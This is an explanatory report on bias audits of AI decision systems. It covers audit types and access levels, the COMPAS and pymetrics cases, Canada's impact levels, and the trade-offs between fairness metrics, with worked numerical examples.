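# Bias Audits of AI Decision Systems: Audit Levels and What Each Can Establish

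## What a bias audit is and who carries it out

An automated decision system is software that makes, or substantially shapes, a decision about a person, such as whom an employer interviews, whom a bank lends to, or which benefit claim an agency investigates. A bias audit is a structured test of whether such a system's results or behaviour differ between groups, measured against criteria the auditor states. The groups are usually those that discrimination law protects, defined by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The auditee is the organisation under examination, whether it built the system or only uses it.

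Outside that definition, people use the word "audit" more loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that people now apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, set a stricter requirement that somebody other than the team that built the system assess a named target against stated expectations, in order to hold someone accountable.

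### A hiring screen from application to decision

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the inner workings of a screening service that the US start-up pymetrics sold to employers. They audited the service in summer 2020. The employer first selects high performers already in the job, typically 50 to 100 people, who play twelve short computer games based on psychological studies. pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison sample drawn from a database of past players.

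An applicant for the job plays the same games. The software converts the play into numerical features (64 of them in the code that Wilson and colleagues read), and the model converts the features into a score. To turn scores into recommendations, pymetrics usually set two cut-offs. Applicants below the 50th percentile are labelled "Not Recommended", those between the 50th and the 70th "Recommended", and those above the 70th "Highly Recommended". The employer receives information about the high scorers, may filter them again by résumé, and interviews some of them. A person then makes the final choice from the applicants who remain.

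### Different treatment and unequal effect

A rejected applicant might complain that such a screen would have scored the same application higher if it had come from a member of another group. This is disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating a person differently because of group membership. The applicant might instead complain that the screen applies the same rule to everyone but rejects one group far more often. This is disparate impact, and whether the law forbids it depends on the setting.

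An auditor can find that men and women pass at different rates without finding that the system treats otherwise identical applicants differently by sex, and vice versa. Suppose a hiring screen rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment, and 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men who apply have such a gap. Then 70 percent of women and 90 percent of men pass. But an auditor who submits the same résumé twice, once under the name John and once under Joan, will see no difference in the result, because the rule doesn't use the name.

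Now suppose that 60 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified, and that a different screen passes every qualified man but rejects ten of the qualified women because it marks down women's first names. Fifty women and fifty men pass, so the totals are equal even though ten women have lost an interview because of their sex. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a subtler version, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals.

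The two kinds of test can give opposite results on the same material. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rate 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. When they counted a 4 or better as a pass, White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants. They then made eight versions of each application that differed only in the name, pronouns and similar signals of race and gender. The model rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White versions.

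The group comparison was statistically imprecise, and on its own it could not distinguish bias in the model from differences in qualifications between groups in the pool. The direction of the name effect also does not generalize to all language models, since other studies from the same period found the opposite.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a name test measures. *What's in a Name?* (2024), a similar experiment on language models, argues that the test isolates the effect of names, not of race itself, and therefore classifies any gap it finds as disparate impact. Gaebler and colleagues treat the name as a signal of race. Whichever label a court would prefer, the auditor has measured how the system responds when the name changes and the rest of the file stays the same.

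### Where bias enters

Bias can first enter the hiring screen through its training data. If an employer has mostly promoted men, the model learns to recognise how those men play. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a similar problem at Amazon, where an internal recruiting tool learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

The target comes next. This is what the model predicts, and it is often a stand-in for what its users want to know. A "high performer", for example, is anyone the employer's performance records rate as one, and those records reflect the judgement of the managers who wrote them. In the best-known case, a widely used algorithm for allocating extra medical care used patients' predicted costs as a proxy for their needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm passed many of them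 over. A target closer to actual need almost doubled the number of Black patients selected.

Deleting race and sex from the inputs leaves proxies, which are variables that carry information about group membership, such as a postcode or a job held mostly by women. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from their applications, but the gaps between groups hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

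Someone then chooses a cut-off, and that choice sometimes determines which group does better. Using the same ratings from the Texas data, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass. White applicants did better when a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly level when a 3 was enough.

The people who use the output come last, and testing the software alone does not cover them. A recruiter can still make biased choices from a fair shortlist, and Vecchione and colleagues warn that a "fair" tool may just move bias to a later and more opaque stage. They cite a review of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring, which found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview, although only 13 of the experiments followed applicants as far as a job offer.

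Users also choose settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, the product wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, and Amazon objected that it recommended 99 percent for public safety work. An auditor who tests only the recommended settings learns little about how a police department will run the software.

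### From paired applicants to COMPAS

The audit method is older than AI decision systems. Vecchione and colleagues recount that American civic groups and researchers surveyed discrimination in their own communities in the 1940s and 1950s, when they had no civil rights statutes to enforce and could only persuade. In the 1970s the US housing department sponsored large in-person tests. In such studies, as *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes them, researchers send two closely matched testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlord and record how each fares, repeating this many times. Researchers later used written applications instead of testers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each, and reported in 2004 that employers called back applicants with Black-sounding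 names markedly less often. Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 that researchers use the same approach to test algorithms.

The most famous audit of an algorithm compared risk scores with what defendants later did, instead of using pairs. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request, traced 7,214 defendants for two years, and published the results in 2016. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

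The vendor, Northpointe, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, Equivant, says that the journalists ignored the two groups' different base rates (the share of each group that reoffended) and that the scores are equally accurate for both. ProPublica's own counts give some support to the claim of equal accuracy. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica replied that the incorrect predictions were wrong in different ways for the two groups.

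*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes, as is now usual, that both sides were right. They had used different measures, which cannot both be equal across groups when base rates differ. In the Broward data, the base rates were about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Since then, auditors who report "bias" or "no bias" have had to say which measure they used.

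### Who audits

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people working in the field, classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. An organisation's own staff carry out a first-party audit, as when Amazon reviewed its recruiting tool internally and then abandoned it. A contractor carries out a second-party audit, as when the consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring vendor HireVue. ProPublica's work on Northpointe was a third-party audit because the two had no contract.

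An auditor's relationship to the company affects both what they can examine and what they can publish. First-party auditors can usually see the code and get faults repaired, but their employers seldom publish the findings. Third-party auditors can publish freely, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that researchers and civil society groups in this role are vital to oversight of AI in Europe. However, they struggle to get the information they need, and Birhane and colleagues add that companies may retaliate against them. A contractor's agreement with the company provides access but can also restrict what the public learns. HireVue, for example, made its final report available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results.

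The labels are in dispute. pymetrics marketed the work of Wilson and colleagues as a "third-party audit", and many researchers protested in an open letter because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The auditors call it a "cooperative audit". They took the money as a grant to their university, received all of it before delivering any findings, and kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem. These terms are serious protections against the company buying a favourable result, but they don't address the audit's scope, and the auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of fairness measure.

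Other writers classify auditors differently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines the second party as a customer, or someone the customer hires, who checks that a supplier has kept to its contract. A public agency that tests a system it is buying would be an example. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contractual tie to the auditee "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. A reader therefore learns very little from the word "independent" on an audit report's cover, and more from finding out who paid for the audit and who could have stopped its publication.

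### Audits, inspections and impact assessments

*Examining the Black Box*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes a bias audit from a broader regulatory inspection. In a bias audit, the auditor tests one hypothesis, such as racial bias in the outcomes, by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs. For example, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial face-analysis products on photographs of people with a wide range of skin types and found that the products, taken together, performed worst on darker-skinned women. A regulatory inspection covers the whole system and its compliance with law or other norms, and can include bias tests. The inspector may read code, demand data, interview developers and watch how staff use the output, which requires either the auditee's cooperation or legal powers.

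The organisation building or buying a system usually conducts an impact assessment before launch, and tries to foresee harms of every kind. Canada's federal government requires one for its automated decision systems, using an online questionnaire that produces a risk level and a matching set of obligations. The Ada Lovelace Institute also recognises a retrospective form, the impact evaluation, which examines a system's effects on a population once it is in use. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes audits from impact assessments mainly by their outcome, because an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

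Wilson and colleagues found that pymetrics' standard process reasonably ensured compliance with the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which no group's pass rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, whether Black women fared worse than Black people or women overall, how models customised for particular clients behaved, or what happened to real applicants after launch. Their paper lists these limits openly, but a vendor can easily announce that its system "passed its bias audit" without mentioning them, and an employer reading the sales brochure may never learn what the audit covered.

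## How audit levels are set

There is no agreed scale of audit levels. Researchers and governments have published several, which between them grade four things: the access the auditor has, the confidence the auditor claims, the risk of the system, and the part of the organisation the auditor examines. Depending on the scheme, "Level 4" can mean that the auditor may compare a model's predictions with true outcomes, that the auditor claims enough confidence to satisfy the parties to an arms treaty, or that a decision may harm someone permanently.

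### Access to the system

Most of the vocabulary for access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system any inputs the auditor chooses and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further. The paper also describes an arrangement just short of white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

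They also add a category of their own, outside-the-box access, which covers the material around the model: source code, training data, documentation, details of how the customer uses the system, and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have either this or white-box access without the other. Outside-the-box access may be the more useful of the two for a bias audit. An auditor can't learn from a hiring model's weights that its "high performers" are the people whom managers rated highly, but might learn it from the documentation.

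Papers define these terms differently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the meanings above. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator can see the logs and settings of a system in use but not the model's internals, which is the access an employer has when it rents a screening tool. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* uses "black-box" to mean indirect observation, in which the auditor never interacts with the system. An audit described as "black-box" may therefore not have involved any queries.

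Access also tends to depend on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while internal teams may see everything, and that companies are restricting access further to protect their competitive position. It adds that outsiders, despite their limited access, often notice behaviour in real use that controlled testing misses.

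Some writers number the levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) has three, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022) has the most detailed scale, with seven levels, each of which allows a further kind of fairness check. One stated aim of the scale is to find "the right level of disclosure for a business to feel comfortable". Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits.

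| Level | What the auditor can use | Fairness check it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists and observation of the development process, without contact with the model | Checklist only |
| 2. Model access ("black box") | Queries with invented inputs | Search for inputs that produce biased results |
| 3. Input access | Queries with the real inputs that the developer used for training and validation | Comparison of results between groups |
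| 4. Outcome access ("grey box") | The same, plus the true outcomes | Comparison of errors between groups |
| 5. Parameter control | The same, plus the ability to change the model's parameters | Stability of the bias measures when the model changes |
| 6. Learning goal | The same, plus the objective that the developer trained the model to meet | Trade-off between bias and that objective |
| 7. White box | Everything the developer knows | Review of how the developer chose and built the model |

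In hiring, an auditor at Level 3 can find out whether women pass less often than men. At Level 4, the auditor also knows which people in the data did well in the job, and can test whether the model rejects women who did well more often than men who did well. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) calls the same seven levels "phases", a confusing name because an auditor doesn't go through them in order.

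From Level 2 of the scale upward, every auditor can query the model. ProPublica could not run COMPAS itself, so its bias audit does not fit neatly into any of the seven levels. The same is likely true of any audit that relies on data from a court order or a public records request.

### Confidence in the conclusion

Financial auditors grade their work by how much a reader can rely on it. An accountant who gives limited assurance mostly questions management and checks that the figures look plausible. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests the underlying records, for instance by tracing a sample of invoices to payments, until the risk of having missed a serious error is low but not zero.

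The same distinction applies to pass rates. For limited assurance, a bias auditor could take the vendor's totals, recalculate the ratios and ask about anything unusual. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also draw a sample of applicants from the employer's files and check that the vendor counted each one in the right group and with the right result.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in place of the two that accountants use. They designed the levels for safety and security audits at the companies that build the most capable AI models, not for audits of bias in decisions about individuals.

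An AAL-1 audit ("limited assurance") typically takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of one system, runs private tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, and reads a small set of internal documents. An AAL-2 audit ("moderate") takes months at least. The auditor has grey-box access, reviews records of internal decisions and samples of the training logs, and interviews staff in several departments. With this access and information, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

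An AAL-3 ("high") audit runs for several years, with white-box access to all the company's models, automated monitoring and authority to examine any decision as the company makes it. An AAL-4 ("very high") audit is continuous and uses methods from arms control. Several independently selected teams inspect sites without notice, test the hardware for tampering and rely on logs that the company cannot secretly alter. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

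Bias auditors will rarely need the scheme's hardware checks, but its account of what an auditor accepts without verification does apply to them. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value, so they may catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. At AAL-2, they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not meet some other fields' standards for an audit. A bias auditor who only recalculates a vendor's spreadsheet provides less assurance than an AAL-1 auditor, who also runs independent tests.

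### Risk of the system

In Canada, federal departments must complete an impact assessment questionnaire for automated decision systems, and the result determines what review a system requires. Departments answer the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25 percent of the maximum is in impact Level I, up to 50 percent in Level II, up to 75 percent in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

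Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover the department's measures for managing the risk. Earning at least 80 percent of these points lowers the system's risk score by 15 percent. Suppose a system for assessing benefit claims scores 90 risk points, or 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department also earns 60 of the 75 points for its safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II.

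The drop affects who makes the final decision and who must approve the system. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept these divisions and added sign-off by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II.

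Peer review requirements also increase with the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires no review at Level I, at least one expert and one report at Levels II and III, and at least two experts and two independent reports at Level IV. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

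The directive requires every department to set up tests of its data and model for unintended bias before launch, whatever the system's level. The level determines how many outside reviewers check the department's work. These reviewers mainly assess documents, including evidence of the department's bias tests, and don't have to reproduce the results. A Level IV system therefore gets more reviewers than a Level II system, but its bias tests aren't necessarily more thorough.

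The scoring can also understate risk, because departments that don't know the answer to a risk question must choose the option with the lowest score. Peer reviewers check the answers only from Level II upward, so they won't review a system that a department has wrongly scored at Level I.

### The part of the organisation examined

In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues divide audits into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops a language model, including its procedures for managing risk and assigning responsibility. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model and follows its effects over time. Mökander and colleagues intended the layers to inform one another. For example, an application auditor would use the limits found in a model audit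 to decide where to look.

An employer might use a general-purpose language model to rate résumés. The developer's model audit may find that names have little effect on the model's answers, but the employer has since written its own instructions and chosen its own cut-off. The cut-off alone can change which group does better, as the Texas teaching applications showed. Only an audit of the application, with the employer's instructions and cut-off in place, would detect such effects.

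Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), written for the EU's data protection board, sets audit levels within a single product instead of across the whole supply chain. The model is the trained algorithm, the system is the complete technology around it, and the process runs from a case entering the workflow to someone using the decision. For the pymetrics hiring screen, the model would be the scoring formula, the system would also include the games and cut-offs, and the process would extend to the recruiter's choice among the high scorers. Galdon Clavell directs most of the audit to the stages before and after the model's calculation, because a model that performs well in isolation can still do harm in use.

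Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as if it were the whole. A vendor makes this error when it tests a standard version of its model and announces that its clients' hiring is fair.

### Four levels of evidence

The rest of this report ranks audits in four levels by the evidence the auditor has. No standard sets the numbering. The levels draw on the access categories above, but group totals and decision records have separate levels because auditors often receive one or the other without any access to the software.

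| Level | What the auditor receives | Tests that become possible | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Group totals | Numbers of people assessed and selected in each group, usually from the vendor or employer | Selection rates, impact ratios and basic statistical tests | Days; low |
| 2. Individual decision records | One row per person, with group, score, decision and sometimes inputs and later outcome | Recalculation of the totals; comparisons within jobs, sites and overlapping groups; error rates where outcomes exist | Weeks; moderate, much of it for privacy terms and data cleaning |
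| 3. The auditor's own queries | The ability to submit cases and see the results | Matched cases that differ only in a signal of group membership; search for inputs that produce unequal results | Weeks; low to high, depending on the number of cases and the vendor's cooperation |
| 4. Inside access | Code, model weights, training data, internal documents and staff | Tracing a disparity to its source; retraining; search for an equally useful model with a smaller disparity | Months; high |

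The last column is a rough judgement of effort, not price. The figures from Brundage and colleagues are a poor guide here because there is much less to audit in a hiring screen than in a frontier AI company.

A made-up case shows what each level adds. Two hundred men and 200 women apply to an employer through the same screening tool, and 100 men and 72 women pass. At Level 1 the auditor has only these totals. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 36 percent for women, and the impact ratio is 0.72, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

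At Level 2, the auditor sees that the employer was filling two kinds of job. For warehouse work, 150 men and 80 women applied, and 60 percent of each sex passed. For office work, 50 men and 120 women applied, and 20 percent of each sex passed. The whole gap between men's and women's overall pass rates comes from which job they applied for.

Applicants can be treated unequally even when pass rates are equal, so at Level 3 the auditor submits the same application under a man's and a woman's name and compares the scores. Neither the pass rates nor this comparison explains why the cut-off is so much stricter for office work, the job that most of the women wanted. Someone may have set that cut-off for a good reason or out of habit, and the auditor needs the documents and staff available at Level 4 to find out.

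A higher level does not always include the ones below it. *Gender Shades* tested commercial products by submitting photographs (Level 3), without any customer records. ProPublica had records (Level 2) but no way to submit a case, so neither team could have run the other's test. Even an auditor with the source code may lack data on real applicants. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can interpret an audit properly only if they know the auditor's access and methods, and a level number is at best shorthand for these.

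### Choosing a level

The audit level usually depends first on the stakes. The longer account of Koshiyama's scale, in *Towards algorithm auditing*, gives a rule of thumb: a checklist for low-risk systems, black-box access for low to medium risk, grey-box access for medium risk, and white-box access above that. Sources disagree about how much access hiring tools require. Koshiyama and colleagues list recruitment as a typical use of their Level 3, below credit scoring at Level 4 and facial recognition at Level 5. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* instead recommends a high level of access for hiring tools because they are high-risk. The second view is more convincing because the choice of target is a common source of bias in hiring, and an auditor at Koshiyama's Level 3 never sees the target data.

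The auditee's incentives also matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend more assurance where a company has strong reasons to cut corners, and a vendor whose sales depend on passing the audit has such a reason.

Canada's directive takes reversibility into account, describing the effects of Level I decisions as reversible and brief, and those of Level IV decisions as irreversible and perpetual. A person whom a court wrongly detains before trial cannot get the time back, so there is a strong case for a deep audit before the system scores any defendants. A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, but if many employers use the same screening tool, the applicant may meet the same error at each of them, and a harm that looks small and reversible can last for years.

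The law may set a minimum audit level, which companies can choose to exceed. *Towards algorithm auditing* places the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, at Level 1 of the seven-level scale because it reads the act as requiring auditors to assess only the platforms' processes for reducing risk. It places New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, at Level 4. The Level 4 placement looks too high, because the paper describes the law as calling for measurement of differences in results between subgroups, which the scale allows at Level 3. An auditor with reliable group totals could measure those differences without querying the model.

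The available data often determines the audit level before anyone considers the stakes. A system that has not yet launched has no decision records, so an auditor must test it with queries or examine its internals. An employer who never asked applicants about race cannot supply totals by race. A buyer who signs a contract without audit rights may get only a summary from the vendor. Canada's directive guards against this by requiring the government to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems, and to authorise outside parties to audit them.

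### High on one scale, low on another

An audit can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. In the made-up case above, the auditor could check all 400 applications against the employer's files and then state with near certainty that 50 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women passed. But this claim covers only one employer and one round of hiring, and a reader could not infer from it whether the tool treats women worse than men.

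Deep access does not guarantee a broad conclusion. Wilson and colleagues read pymetrics' source code, but used it mainly to answer a narrow question about the four-fifths rule. An auditor who spends a week reading policies and interviewing managers has covered the whole organisation, but may still not know whether women pass less often than men.

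## Choosing a fairness metric and a threshold

An auditor can compare the rates at which women and men pass. An auditor who also knows which applicants were qualified can compare the mistakes the system makes about each group. These two comparisons often lead to different conclusions, so the auditor has to choose a metric, which is the quantity to compare, and a threshold, which is the largest acceptable difference between the groups.

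### What each metric measures

Most fairness metrics are calculated from four counts. In a hiring screen, true positives (TP) are qualified applicants the system selects, and false positives (FP) are unqualified applicants it selects. False negatives (FN) are qualified applicants it rejects, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified applicants it rejects. "Qualified" stands for whatever outcome the system is meant to predict. A group's base rate, written p, is the share of its members who have this outcome.

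| Metric | Formula for each group | Data needed besides group membership | Complaint it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone assessed | Decisions | Few people in our group get through |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate | Decisions | Our group gets through less often than another |
| Demographic parity difference | Highest group's selection rate − group's selection rate | Decisions | The same complaint, in percentage points |
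| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Decisions, and outcomes for everyone | Qualified people in our group lose out more often |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Decisions, and outcomes for everyone | A risk tool flags more harmless people in our group |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Decisions, and outcomes for the people selected | Our group has to clear a higher bar |
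| Calibration | Share of people at each score who have the outcome | Scores and outcomes | The same score means something different for our group |
| Scoring rate | People above the overall median score / everyone scored | Scores | Our group scores lower |

Several criteria require one or two of these figures to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalised odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Predictive parity requires equal precision. A score is calibrated across groups if, at every score, the same share of each group has the outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off. For example, this happens when most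 of one group's passing scores are just above the cut-off and most of the other's are far above it.

Data requirements rule out some metrics. An employer learns how the people it hired perform, but seldom how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can often estimate precision but not the true or false positive rate. The impact ratio doesn't require any data on job performance. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit company Eticas, consider New York City's choice of the impact ratio for its hiring audits understandable for that reason. They add that equal ratios do not show that a model assesses qualifications accurately.

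Some systems output only a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, New York City's rules use the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the overall median. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

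An audit report should include the formulas for its metrics, because metric names are used inconsistently. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which describes an open-source audit toolkit, uses "statistical parity" to mean that each group makes up an equal share of the people selected, regardless of group size. "Positive" is also ambiguous, since a positive decision in hiring favors the applicant, while in COMPAS it is a high-risk label.

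### A worked example

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 people are qualified, and the system selects 375 people, of whom 300 are qualified. In group B, 300 people are qualified, and the system selects 225 people, of whom 180 are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
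| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.4% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system satisfies both predictive parity and equal opportunity. A critic could truthfully reply that the impact ratio is 0.60 and that an unqualified person in group A is more than twice as likely to be selected as one in group B.

A short derivation shows where the difference in false positive rates comes from. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the system selects TPR × pN of them. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV) / PPV unqualified people. The false positive rate is the number of unqualified people selected divided by all the unqualified people in the group, (1 − p)N:

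FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.60, or 15 percent. For group B it gives 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.60, or 6.4 percent. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate. The selection rate is p × TPR / PPV, so when the two groups have equal precision and true positive rates, the impact ratio is the ratio of their base rates, here 0.30 / 0.50.

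### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova used this formula to explain the dispute over COMPAS. If two groups have different base rates and the system is equally precise for both, the groups cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The only exceptions are a system that produces no false positives and one that never selects anybody who has the outcome.

If precision and true positive rates were the same for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants, with a base rate of 51 percent in the COMPAS data, a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants, with a base rate of 39 percent. ProPublica found that the false positive rate for Black defendants was almost twice the rate for white defendants. The gap was wider because COMPAS also gave high scores to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The base rates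 therefore made some gap unavoidable but did not determine its size.

A designer can choose which equality to give up. In the worked example, the system could keep its precision at 80 percent and lower group A's false positive rate to match group B's, but it would then select only about 129 of the 500 qualified people in group A instead of 300. Or it could let precision differ by selecting 105 unqualified people in group B along with the 180 qualified ones. The groups would then have equalised odds, but precision in group B would fall to 63 percent. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ may be best in at least some cases, and notes that a designer can do this by setting a different cut-off for each group. US law forbids employers to set different cut-offs by race or sex.

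Equalised odds would still leave an impact ratio of 0.76 in the example. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when statistical parity and equalised odds can both hold. Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which in the example is 20 × 0.45, or 9 points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

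Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70 percent of the people in each group who score 0.7 should have the outcome. The other two are balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

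The proof starts from calibration, which requires a group's scores to add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Let p be the share of the group who have the outcome, x their average score, and y the average score of the rest. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x). Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same for both groups, so two groups with different values of p can satisfy the equation only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a human assessor would not avoid the conflict.

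### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that the metrics don't have to be exactly equal across groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of precision and error rates that two groups could have if each metric may differ slightly between them. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many workable combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The worked example is at that limit but still has a solution. If the system selected 350 people in group A, including 285 who were qualified, and 240 in group B, including 184 who were qualified, then precision, true positive rates and false positive rates would each differ by no more than 5 points, although the impact ratio would still be only 0.69.

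Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in five real datasets. In New York employment data covering four racial groups, they found one for every number of people selected. They found none in results from a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points. However, they used the true outcomes in their search. Showing that a suitable set of people exists is easier than building a model that can pick those people in advance.

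How much tolerance a system needs depends on its accuracy. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), if a score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, the balance conditions must fail by at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the average prediction error. With base rates 20 points apart and an average error of 0.4, the two groups' average scores must differ by at least 0.08 among people with the same outcome, and halving the error would halve this minimum.

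*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) turns the same idea into an exact equation for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. The violations of calibration and balance must add up to a "total unfairness budget", which is the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups divide between the two outcomes. A change that doesn't affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one metric to another, while a more accurate model reduces the total.

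If every selected applicant gets a score of 0.80 and every rejected applicant gets 0.23, matching the proportions who were qualified, the worked example has a budget of about 0.036. The gap in false positive rates accounts for about a fifth of this budget. The rest comes from the rejected applicants, of whom 32 percent were qualified in group A and 15 percent in group B. An auditor who checked only precision and true positive rates would have missed this difference.

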